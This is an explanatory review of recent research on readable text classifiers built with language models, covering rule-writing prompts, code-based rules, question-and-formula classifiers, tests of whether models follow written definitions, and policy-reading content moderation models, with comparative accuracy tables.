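ERGO, the method in *From Errors to Rules* (Cui, Xue and colleagues, 2026), writes rules only where the classifier makes mistakes. It starts from a one-line instruction and takes 20 labelled examples at a time. ERGO shows the language model which examples it classified correctly and which it did not, and the model identifies the pairs of classes it confused and writes rules to separate them. ERGO includes the correctly classified examples to stop new rules from breaking cases that already work. The model then rewrites the whole prompt, including its demonstrations, and ERGO keeps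 the version that scores best on validation examples.

In the six-class version of TREC, the classifier sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. TREC labels questions about companies, armies, bands and political parties as "human beings". The class name doesn't suggest this, and most readers would say that "What is the first personal computer company?" asks for a thing. In one run, ERGO misclassified a question about a Japanese electronics company as "entities" and wrote a rule that questions about organizations belong under "human beings". That rule corrected more than 25 test questions.

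Cui and colleagues compared ERGO with other ways of writing prompts on eight data sets, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most about 200 training examples, and five runs of each method. The table gives accuracy in percent. The third column gives the share of errors made with a demonstrations-only prompt that fell in the three most commonly confused pairs of classes.

| Data set | Classes | Errors in top three pairs | 20 varied demonstrations | MIPROv2 | GEPA | ERGO |
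|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 61% | 89.3 | 84.6 | 85.3 | 90.0 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 22% | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.2 | 94.4 |
| RTE | 2 | 100% | 91.3 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.2 |
| Ethos | 2 | 100% | 85.4 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 88.1 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 2 | 100% | 93.2 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.8 |
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 17% | 72.7 | 73.9 | 72.9 | 71.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 17% | 70.8 | 69.2 | 68.7 | 66.8 |
| MASSIVE | 60 | 18% | 89.2 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 87.8 |
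| Average | | | 85.6 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.6 |

The averages are almost identical, and only APE, at 82.2, was significantly worse. Cui and colleagues argue that rules do better when errors cluster around a boundary that can be described in words, and do worse when many overlapping classes each cause a few errors. On 20 Newsgroups, where the classifier sorts messages into 20 discussion topics, ERGO's rules relied on keywords that appeared in several topics.

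TREC fits this account, but the benefit over demonstrations was small. Twenty varied examples, with no search, scored 89.3%, 0.7 points below ERGO. Compared with demonstrations, the rule raised accuracy on "human beings" by 5.5 points but lowered it on locations and abbreviations by 3 to 4 points. The company mainly gains a sentence that its staff can read and reuse.

The CLINC150 result needs a further explanation, because the errors are spread over many pairs of classes. The dataset contains requests to a digital assistant, and several of its 150 classes form pairs, one for doing something and one for asking about it, such as setting up a reminder and checking one. ERGO wrote a general rule that creating or changing something belongs to the "update" class, which covered several rare confusions at once. This plausibly explains the result, but a count of confused pairs would not have predicted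 it.

The researchers then tested their theory on six data sets they had not used to form it, and ERGO did not come first on any of them. On three, the errors were widely scattered, as the theory predicts for data sets where ERGO loses. The other three had concentrated errors, including AG News, where 69% of errors fell in the top three pairs and ERGO came fifth of six methods. Cui and colleagues explain that the names of the news topics already make the distinctions clear, so there was no hidden convention to find. Scattered errors are therefore a fairly good sign that rules will not help much. Concentrated errors do not guarantee that rules will help, so someone has to read them to see whether they have a common cause.

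A strong model can write the rules for a weaker one. On TREC, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 51.4% with the one-line instruction, 84.7% with rules it wrote itself, and 86.2% with rules from Sonnet 4.5. Gemma 3 27B gained nothing on TREC from its own rules.

*From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) describes a way to handle large sets of classes without filling the prompt with rules. A retrieval step first selects the classes that might fit an input. The method then adds rules written for pairs of classes that the model has confused before, and the model chooses a class in a single call.

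### Guidelines from annotators' reasons

ERGO has to infer from the labels why a company counts as a human being, though the people who assigned the labels could explain their reasons. *iPOE* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2026) starts from explanations of individual labelling decisions, turns them into guidelines, and then searches for a better set by adding, removing, merging and reordering them. On four data sets, the guidelines improved results by up to 31% over prompts without guidelines and by up to 35% over prompts with randomly chosen ones. Explanations written by a language model worked as a substitute for human ones.

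Another version of the study, by Li, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues (2026), reports gains of up to 39% and adds a check on interpretability, in which people and language models were asked which guidelines had contributed to their decisions. Agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 at best, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.65 means agreement in about 83% of cases. This suggests that people and models can read the guidelines similarly, but a model's report of which guideline it used may not be accurate.

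### Rules that run as programs

A language model still has to interpret a written rule, however clear the rule is. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a system in which a language model writes each rule as a short Python function, so the finished classifier runs without a language model. The function may use a regular expression, which is a pattern that matches text.

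CLIPPER takes its method from SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999. Suppose the phone company wants to separate cancellations, which are 14% of its messages, from everything else. Every message starts with a default score of

½ ln(0.14 / 0.86) = −0.91

and the classifier will choose cancellation only if the rules push the total above zero. The program then weights the messages so that cancellations and other messages count equally overall, and shows the language model a sample of up to 100. The model writes one rule. If the rule matches cancellations with a total weight of p and other messages with a total weight of q, its score is

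½ ln(p / q)

apart from a small correction that avoids division by zero. With p = 0.20 and q = 0.02, the score is 1.15, so a message that matches this rule alone totals 0.24 and counts as a cancellation. A weaker rule, with p = 0.06 and q = 0.03, scores 0.35 and cannot tip the balance by itself. After each rule, the program lowers the weight of the cancellations it matched and raises the weight of the messages it matched wrongly, so the next sample concentrates on what the rules still get wrong. For three classes, the company would train three such classifiers and take the highest score.

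These rules meet the strict standard of faithfulness because the computer runs them exactly as written. Anyone who can read the code can see that a rule matching the word "cancel" will also match "please don't cancel my appointment". In experiments on tables of data, the rulebooks typically had about 5 to 14 rules, though a single rule can contain several conditions.

On five text data sets with 750 training examples each, CLIPPER's average error was 14.8%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER and 21.3% for the best of the other interpretable methods. Its error was 2.0% on spam text messages but between 19% and 25% on sentences from reviews. Reviews are harder because a program has to list the many different ways people can express disappointment in a film, while spam often contains telltale phrases and links.

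Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with other rule and tree learners but not with fine-tuned language models. A rough comparison is possible on five kinds of request from Banking77, a collection of bank customers' messages. With 200 training examples, CLIPPER classified 92.0% of the test messages correctly. The task comes from *RuleChef* (2026), which presents a rival system for writing rules and reports an F1 of 98.0% for simple prompting of a language model and 95.0% for logistic regression on sentence vectors. F1 and accuracy should be close because the five classes are equally common in the test set. Replacing the language model with fixed code therefore lowered accuracy by about 6 points on an easy task. RuleChef did far worse when Kumar and colleagues ran it with the small model they used for CLIPPER, and its rules matched only about half the messages.

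The programs did poorly when there were many classes. CLIPPER was trained on 3,302 patient notes to choose which of 55 medical calculators a note called for, and it was right 28.5% of the time. SLIPPER, which uses only which words a note contains, was right 30.9% of the time.

### Ten questions and a formula

Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) propose a compromise in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about each input, and logistic regression weighs the answers to choose a class. The model also proposes the questions. It then receives data on which classes were confused, how often each question was answered "yes" for each class and how much accuracy depended on each question. It replaces the weak questions, and the program keeps the new set if that set does better in cross-validation on the training examples.

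A reader can see the questions, the answers and the weights, but not how the model arrived at each answer. The method is similar to Šuppa and Kopčan's, which fed optimized questions into a fitted formula, but it is easier to inspect because it uses only ten questions.

The team used Claude Haiku 4.5 and 500 examples per data set, a fifth of them for testing. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three splits of the data.

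| Task | First ten questions | Revised questions | Zero-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (four news topics) | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| GoEmotions (seven emotions in online comments) | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| HELOC (credit risk) | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

HELOC accounts for most of the method's advantage. When asked directly whether each applicant was a credit risk, the model classified about 81% of them as risks, although only half of the test cases were, so its accuracy was little better than chance. The revised questions were simple thresholds that a credit officer could check, such as whether an applicant had fewer than 15 satisfactory accounts.

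A spreadsheet could also check the HELOC questions, because HELOC is a table of numbers that the researchers converted into text. Rudin had already argued that simple models suffice for this kind of data. The comparison is also uneven, because the questions and weights came from 400 labelled examples and the zero-shot prompt had none. The 2.3-point lead on GoEmotions is too small to trust with about 100 test comments per split.

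Neither Cui and colleagues nor Butler and colleagues included a comparison with fine-tuning, but a rough one is possible for AG News. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) reports AG News results for DistilBERT, a small fine-tuned language model, and for Naive Bayes, an old method that adds up the evidence from individual words.

| Classifier | Accuracy on AG News |
|---|---|
| Ten revised questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 |
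| ERGO, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.1 |
| 20 varied demonstrations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7 |
| Naive Bayes | 89.1 |
| Zero-shot prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.7 |
| Fine-tuned DistilBERT | 90.6 |

The three studies used different test articles and different numbers of labels, so differences of a point or two mean little. Fine-tuning has at most a small lead over a plain prompt in these studies.

The 8.4-point gap between the ten questions and the zero-shot prompt is more informative, since Butler and colleagues used the same model and articles for both. The prompt is as readable as the questions, so the loss on this task came from requiring the decision to follow from ten answers and a formula that a person could check. The questions scored lower even though they had the benefit of labelled examples, which the prompt lacked.

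## Whether the written text governs what the model does

The phone company's staff can read every word of a plain prompt without knowing whether the model uses those words to sort messages, whereas anyone can check how the answers in the ten-question classifier lead to a class. Researchers investigate whether a model follows its prompt by changing the text and recording which of the model's answers change.

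| Change to the company's prompt | Result if the model follows the text |
|---|---|
| Replace the instruction with a question about grammar | The model stops sorting by topic |
| Swap the descriptions of billing and technical | The two classes trade messages |
| Reverse a rule, so that disputed charges count as technical | Disputed charges move and nothing else does |
| Reword the instruction without changing its meaning | No message moves |
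| Delete the rule about disputed charges | Only messages that depended on the rule move |

One test is not enough, because a model that ignored the prompt entirely would pass the rewording test perfectly.

### Wrong instructions that still work

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 prompts for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some described the task, some asked for a different one, such as deciding whether the text was sports news, and some contained an irrelevant remark about making stock from bonito flakes. Models trained on a few labelled examples learned as fast with an irrelevant remark in the prompt as with a proper instruction.

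Those models could learn the task from the examples, but T0++, a model with 11 billion weights that had already trained on many tasks phrased as instructions, was given none. When asked whether the text was grammatically correct, it still gave the right answer to the original task 78% of the time, the same as with a proper instruction. A model that judged grammar would have scored 52.7%, because all the sentences were grammatical and it would always have answered yes. T0++ could apparently guess the task from two sentences and a yes-or-no question. Webson and Pavlick warned that the illusion of instruction following can be worse than having no instructions.

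When given no examples, T0++ was also the only model they tested that did significantly worse on every category of faulty prompt. Newer models respond more clearly to what the text says. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, gave nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, definitions of toxic language taken from the wrong data set. Narrow definitions, which required an attack on someone's race, religion or similar trait, made the models flag too few comments, by 7 to 12 percentage points. Broad definitions made them flag too many, by 9 to 13 points.

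A wrong definition of toxicity is a milder change than a question about grammar, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Still, these models adjusted their decisions to the text they received. Their average reported confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they had, so users could not have told from it that the definition was wrong.

### Layout, wording and order

Models can also react to prompt changes that should make no difference. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the layout of prompts, including capitalization, spacing, and whether a colon followed the word "Passage". They tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks, with one or five demonstrations. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. The best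 layout for one model was often not the best for another. In a wider search, GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points.

More recent results suggest that better models are less sensitive to how an instruction is worded. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) had Qwen3 models rank passages by whether they answered a search query, using ten wordings of the same instruction. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, the smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, scored between 0.20 and 0.48 depending on the wording, while the model with 8 billion weights scored between 0.69 and 0.73.

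However, accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many answers change. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, asked four models of 7 to 9 billion weights to classify political events using a codebook, the document in which social scientists define their categories. When the team listed the same categories in reverse order, 21.2% of the answers changed, but accuracy only rose from 61.9% to 62.5%. A company that measured only accuracy would have missed these changes, but a customer whose message went to a different team because someone reordered the prompt would probably consider it a fault.

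### Definitions against label names

Codebooks make a good test because researchers often define a familiar word in an unfamiliar way. One American data set counts a rally in support of a politician as a protest, and another coding scheme excludes it. A model that relies on the ordinary meaning of "protest" will misclassify such rallies under one of the two definitions.

Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested whether models follow written category definitions, using codebooks for American protests, political violence in Pakistan, and party manifestos, and open models of 7 to 12 billion weights. In one test, they changed a category's definition to exclude documents that discussed an elephant, and added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the document. The label should change only when both additions are present, so a model passes if it answers correctly in all four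 combinations. The two models they tested did poorly. Accuracy also fell when they replaced the category names with neutral ones such as LABEL_1, and when they swapped the names among the definitions.

The models' individual errors fit this pattern. Mistral-7B put a sentence about education funding under welfare, though the codebook excludes education from that category. It labelled a demonstration as a rally when the article's first sentence contained the word "rally".

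Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, used the same three codebooks to test whether a model follows label names or definitions when the two conflict. They moved every definition to a different label, then counted how many answers matched the new definitions and how many matched the original labels. The table gives percentages for 200 documents per codebook.

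| Codebook | Mistral-7B, new definition | Mistral-7B, original label | Llama-3.3-70B, new definition | Llama-3.3-70B, original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American protests | 16.5 | 56.0 | 24.5 | 57.0 |
| Violence in Pakistan | 6.0 | 15.5 | 24.5 | 45.0 |
| Party manifestos | 3.0 | 28.5 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

The larger model followed the new definitions more often than the smaller one on two of the three codebooks, but on all three, both models kept to the original labels much more often than they followed the new definitions. Most of the remaining answers matched neither. When the team repeated the test on Mistral-7B with ten rearrangements and 1,000 documents per codebook, the model followed the new definitions 3% to 13% of the time.

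Swapping labels is a harsh test, since even a careful person might think a definition of protest under the heading "mobilize" was a printing error. He and colleagues found similarly low scores in their swap test, but note that some of the old names remained elsewhere in their prompts. They also did not give the test to human coders. None of these swap tests used a model with more than 70 billion weights, so the results may understate how well the strongest current models would do.

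Definitions do help when they agree with the class names. He and colleagues raised macro-F1 from 0.457 with names alone to 0.574 with short definitions, and to 0.633 when they added examples and rules for borderline cases. Adding Šuppa and Kopčan's conventions to Jev's questions as plain sentences also raised scores. Both the text and the class name therefore influence the answers. If the phone company reserves "cancellation" for customers who ask to end their contract, the name conflicts with the rule, and a name like "request to end contract" would probably work better.

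Sometimes the problem is the text itself. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people classified the same texts with an existing codebook and then with a clearer, longer one, and agreement among them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the people, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64, but Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer codebook. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), a follow-up to *Codebook LLMs*, uses agreement among experts as a practical test of whether a codebook is complete. The company could do the same by asking two supervisors to sort 100 messages using only the prompt. If they often disagree, the prompt needs revision before anyone can judge whether the model follows it.

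### Counting what one edit changes

Suppose that with the company's prompt, the model classifies most requests for refunds after an outage as technical. The supervisor adds a sentence saying that these requests belong in billing. She then runs both prompts on 1,000 messages whose correct classes under the new rule are known.

| Kind of message | Number | Moved to the right class | Moved to a wrong class | Unchanged |
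|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage refund, previously sent to technical | 34 | 25 | 0 | 9 |
| Outage refund, already sent to billing | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Outage report with no refund request | 110 | 0 | 20 | 90 |
| Anything else | 850 | 6 | 4 | 840 |
| Total | 1,000 | 31 | 24 | 945 |

Accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, because 31 messages moved to the right class and 24 to a wrong one. The edit moved 25 of the 34 messages it was meant to move, or 74%. It also changed the class of 30 of the 960 messages that the rule does not cover, or 3.1%. Six of those 30 changes were improvements, but they still count as unintended because the rule does not apply to those messages.

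Some answers change even when the prompt stays the same, as 2.7% of Jev's did on repeated requests. At that rate, about 26 of the 960 messages would get a different answer by chance, so the supervisor should also run the old prompt twice. But 20 outage reports would not all change in the same direction by chance. The model has evidently applied the new sentence to outages in general, and the supervisor can try adding that the sentence applies only if the customer asks for money back.

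Casanova and colleagues also counted the errors that a prompt corrected and the correct answers that it spoiled. Adding a data set's own definition of toxicity changed 11.3% of the labels and raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. Since there were only two labels, this implies that the definition corrected between 6 and 7 of every 100 labels and spoiled about 5. Across all the prompts they tried, including ones with demonstrations, only 34.8% of the original errors became correct. Mistral-Small-24B, which corrected the most errors when given one of the wrong definitions, also spoiled the most correct answers.

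Deleting a rule shows which answers depend on it. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) defines a score for this that allows for random variation. The researchers run the full prompt ten times and keep the example only if one answer appears in at least 70% of the runs. They then delete one segment, run the prompt again, and compute

(share with full prompt − share without the segment) / (share with full prompt)

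with negative values set to zero. Suppose that "You charged me twice, fix it or I'm leaving" goes to billing in nine of ten runs, but in only three of ten without the rule about disputed charges. The rule's score is (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9, or 0.67. A sentence whose deletion changes nothing scores zero. A zero does not prove that the model ignores the sentence, because another sentence may say much the same thing.

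Reversing a rule is a stricter test than deleting it, because the model must give a specific new answer, but it is easy to confuse with changing the facts. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) describes training a small model on pairs of situations in which changing one condition changes the correct action. The trained model got both halves of a pair right 98.7% of the time, compared with 30% for the baseline. But a model that had memorized typical policies could also do this. The paper therefore does not call the result rule-following until a further test has kept the facts fixed, changed only the rule, and compared the results with those for deleted and shuffled rules.

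### Control through the weights

To change a rule in a fine-tuned classifier, the company would relabel the affected training messages and retrain the model. This takes longer than editing a sentence, and it can also have side effects, which the supervisor can count with the same table. But it can work even if the model tends to ignore written definitions.

Editing the prompt of a model that has already been fine-tuned is less promising. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each codebook's original labels, then repeated the swap test. The share of answers matching the original labels rose in all six cases, by 5 to 29 percentage points, while the share matching the new definitions changed by only −3.9 to +2.0 points. These results are unsurprising because the training had rewarded the original labels. The team did not retrain the models on labels that matched the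 new definitions, so the results show only that fine-tuning on the original labels made the models more likely to keep giving those labels after the definitions changed.

Their experiments with demonstrations suggest that new labels would have had a strong effect. When the prompt contained new definitions and old demonstrations, Mistral-7B's F1 against the new definitions was about 0.02. When the team relabelled the same demonstrations to match, F1 rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. A company that changes a rule in a prompt but leaves the old examples in place may therefore see almost no effect.

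Fine-tuning can make a model less sensitive to wording. Choi fine-tuned the three Qwen3 models with LoRA, using one fixed instruction in each training run, and tested them on the ten other wordings. Choi measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of the ten ranking scores.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After, with a short training instruction | After, with a detailed one |
|---|---|---|---|
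| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Fine-tuning cut sensitivity by more than half in the two smaller models. The largest model already had low sensitivity, and neither of the two training instructions changed it by a statistically reliable amount, although the difference between the instructions was reliable. Gemma-2-9B showed a weaker difference in the same direction, but Mistral-7B did not. On a product search task, the effect of fine-tuning also depended on the scoring method. It seemed to increase sensitivity when Qwen3-8B wrote out its answer, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two possible labels.

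Choi reworded the instruction but never changed the rule. Lower sensitivity to wording could therefore mean that a model interprets the task correctly however it is phrased, or that it has learned the task from the training examples and relies less on the instruction. Mishra and colleagues' results make the second explanation plausible. To tell the two apart, a study would have to reword some rules and reverse others on the same fine-tuned model.

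Prompts can work better than fine-tuning for other kinds of control. In 2025, the AxBench benchmark compared ways of steering a model to include a chosen concept in its writing. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and direct edits to the model's internal activations generally did worse. But bringing up a topic is a much looser requirement than moving one kind of message and leaving the rest alone. Developers can also combine prompting and fine-tuning by training a model to read whatever policy it receives, as they have done for content moderation.

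### Explaining a fine-tuned model afterwards

A company can also fine-tune for accuracy first and look for a readable explanation later, much as Breiman advised. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *J-Miner* with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion weights, on six two-class tasks such as detecting spam, toxicity and sarcasm. Accuracy across the six tasks ranged from 50.0% to 76.2% before fine-tuning and from 85.5% to 98.0% after it. A model this small follows instructions poorly, so the gain would probably be smaller with a larger model.

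J-Miner looks for the explanation inside the network. At each layer, the model holds a vector for every token of the message. The method estimates how that vector affects the model's final word scores, and lists the words it favours most. A variable named "bad" is on if "bad" appears in any of these lists for the message, and off otherwise. J-Miner keeps the 16 variables that best separate the classifier's two decisions and fits a formula to those decisions:

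score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₆c₁₆

Each c is 1 if its variable is on and 0 if it is off, and a positive score means the first class. On new texts, the formula agreed with the fine-tuned classifier 88.8% of the time on average, from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for spam. With a single variable, average agreement was 76.7%.

The variables' names should be read with care, because the named word appeared in the text in fewer than 10% of cases where a variable was on. For the message "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variable "amazing" was on because of the word "soooo", though the variables "bad" and "worse" outweighed it. To check that the variables have some connection to the classifier's behaviour, Gao and colleagues deleted the words that had switched on the most influential one. The classifier's score moved in the predicted direction 12 percentage points more often, on average, than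 after random deletions. As they note, deleting words can change several variables at once, so the test does not isolate the effect of one.

The formulas give the wrong account of the remaining 11.2% of decisions, and they are less reliable when the classifier is wrong. The fine-tuned classifiers made 281 mistakes on the test sets, and the formulas reproduced only 66.2% of them, compared with roughly 90% of the correct decisions. With two classes, a formula that disagrees with a mistaken classifier must give the correct answer. An auditor who relied on the formulas would therefore believe the classifiers had been right in about 95 of those 281 cases, and would miss mistakes the audit was meant to find.

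High agreement does not prove that two systems use the same method. This also applies to EXTC's rulebook, which its final model never receives as input. When Gao and colleagues fitted the same 16 variables to the correct labels instead of the classifier's decisions, agreement with the classifier was still 88.7%.

An auditor could use the formula to find suspicious patterns, such as a toxicity classifier that gives weight to the name of a religion, and then test the classifier itself on edited messages. Editing the formula, like editing EXTC's rulebook, would not change the classifier. The company could let the formula make the decisions instead, but the formulas averaged 86.3% accuracy on the six tasks, compared with 92.0% for the fine-tuned classifiers.

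The formulas can also run without the classifier. Gao and colleagues trained a separate model with 33 million weights to predict from the text which variables are on. With these predictions, the unchanged formulas matched the classifier's decisions 91.1% of the time, more often than they did with the classifier's own variables. But the smaller model set an average of 3.7 of the 16 variables differently from the classifier, so the higher agreement does not make this version a better account of how the classifier decides.

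## Deployed classifiers that read their policy as text

Online platforms have a strong interest in classifiers they can correct by editing a sentence, because their staff write long policies about what people may post, revise them often, and may have to explain why a post was removed. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's. Several companies now offer moderation classifiers that read the policy itself.

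### From a written policy to a label

A traditional moderation classifier learns patterns that separate violations from other posts. It is trained on thousands of posts that people have labeled according to the policy, but not on the policy itself. When the policy changes, people have to label posts again and retrain the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models, with about 20 and 120 billion weights, that take a policy and a post together as input. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a label.

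OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), produced with ROOST, a group that builds open safety tools, recommends writing such policies in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and short examples near the boundary. In its sample spam policy, every rule has a number. Rule SP2.a covers unsolicited promotion, such as an advertisement for a course, while SP0.d allows a single promotion in context, such as a welcome guide for a new subscriber. The model can return the rule number and a sentence of explanation with its label, so a moderator who disagrees knows which rule to check. If the platform decides to allow course advertisements, its staff rewrite SP2.a, and the model reads the new version with the next post.

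The guide puts the best policy length at 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can give reasonable output at about 10,000. Bluesky's policy would be roughly 4,000 tokens and Meta's about 35,000. A platform may therefore have to shorten its policy or split it up, and an auditor would then have to check that the version the model reads matches the one users see.

The model's explanation also needs checking. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the written reasoning can include invented content and misstate the policy. A cited rule shows the moderator where to look, but finding out whether the label depended on that rule requires tests that delete or reverse it.

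### Training a model to follow unfamiliar policies

The policy is plain text, but fine-tuning produced much of the model's skill in applying it. OpenAI says it trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool that gpt-oss-safeguard is based on, with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model when its labels under written policies matched those of human experts. This was meant to teach it how a policy leads to a judgement, so that it could also apply policies it had not seen.

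OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model labelled it correctly under all of them. The table also gives F1 on two public data sets, OpenAI's own from 2022 and ToxicChat, which contains messages to a chatbot. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct under all policies | 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, before safety training | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
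| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b, before safety training | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |

Fine-tuning raised the larger model's score by 13.8 points when it applied several policies at once, and by about 2.5 points on each public set. A model can score below 50% with several policies and still get most individual judgements right, because it must be right on every policy to score. OpenAI does not say how many policies it used, but with ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score 46.3%.

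OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. It gives no scores, so the size of the gap is unknown, but it has little reason to understate its own model's accuracy.

A model could do well in such training by learning what hate speech usually looks like and ignoring the policy. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) prevented this in *CoPE* by writing at least five versions of each policy, from permissive to strict, so that the same post violated some versions and not others. They then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B with LoRA. CoPE had an F1 of 91% for hate speech on posts and policy versions it had not seen, compared with 87% for GPT-4o. Both scored 84% on Ethos, a hate speech data set from other researchers. The Ethos result is probably the better guide, because the unseen policies in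 the first test were variants of the training policies. Two of the CoPE researchers work for Zentropi, the company behind the model.

Developers' own tests of adaptability may not predict how a model handles a real platform's policy. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) trained Shieldstral, a model with 3 billion weights, on 54.1 million examples, each asking one yes-or-no question about a text or image. On categories that differed from those in training, its F1 was 0.913, close to gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's 0.941. But when Majumdar and colleagues gave Shieldstral Bluesky's policy, it flagged 34% of a random sample of posts, although people judged only 2.7% to be violations. Its F1 was 0.13, compared with 0.35 for a general-purpose Mistral model. The long policy may have been too different from the short questions in its training data.

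Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, scored 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model it came from scored 0.44. Safety training on one set of rules can therefore make a model worse at following a different set.

### Policies with exceptions

In *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation by researchers at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, gpt-oss-safeguard had great difficulty with rules that modify one another. The researchers gave models 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with policies at three levels of difficulty, and asked which rules the conversation broke. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model named exactly the right set of rules.

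| Policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule per call | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, one rule per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 16 separate rules | 38.6 | 46.5 | 54.0 | 47.8 |
| About 29 rules, with exceptions and conditions | 2.0 | 42.3 | 35.3 | 51.5 |
| About 33 rules, written in invented terms | 0.2 | 8.0 | 12.9 | 12.1 |

The second level includes exceptions like the phone company's rule that a disputed charge counts as billing even if the customer threatens to leave. At that level, gpt-oss-safeguard almost never found the full set when it read the whole policy, but it succeeded 42.3% of the time when it judged one rule per call. Part of that gain came from the benchmark's prior selection of the parts of the policy relevant to each rule. A platform would have to make that selection itself and pay for about 29 calls per conversation instead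 of one.

The scoring is strict, because the average conversation broke about six rules and a single mistake counted as failure. A platform that only needs to decide whether to remove a post would see fewer errors. Language models wrote the policies and voted on the correct answers. Experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they checked, but wrong labels may still explain some of the failures. Many of the errors are familiar, though. The tested models matched a word in the conversation to a rule without checking who had said it or whether the speaker was denying it, and they applied exceptions because of one suggestive phrase.

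### A comparison on Bluesky's own posts

Majumdar and colleagues compared prompted models with the moderation system Bluesky runs, which combines a commercial classifier with human moderators. They labelled 4,000 posts themselves. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 with the full policy had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's system.

This is weak evidence about whether readable prompts can match fine-tuning. Only about 27 of the random posts were violations. Gemini caught roughly 18 of them, and Bluesky's system caught three. Everything Bluesky's system flagged was a violation, so it may have been more cautious about flagging posts. The relevant comparison would have been with a classifier fine-tuned on the researchers' labels, but no one had trained one.

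Their tests with different amounts of policy text are more informative, because the model stays the same. Given only the labels' names and short descriptions, models flagged far too many posts. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. The text clearly affected the decisions, although Gemma 4 cited only about half of the policy's 177 rules when explaining its decisions on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated. Some of the uncited rules may not have applied to any of the posts.

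Even a detailed policy leaves some cases undecided. When Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 gave different labels under the same policy, two of the researchers judged which label was better, and their agreement was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.27).

### The cost of reading the policy every time

A policy-reading model processes the policy again with every item, whereas a fine-tuned classifier reads only the item. If the phone company has a 500-token policy and a typical message is 50 tokens long, the policy-reading model reads 11 times as many tokens as the classifier, not counting any reasoning it writes.

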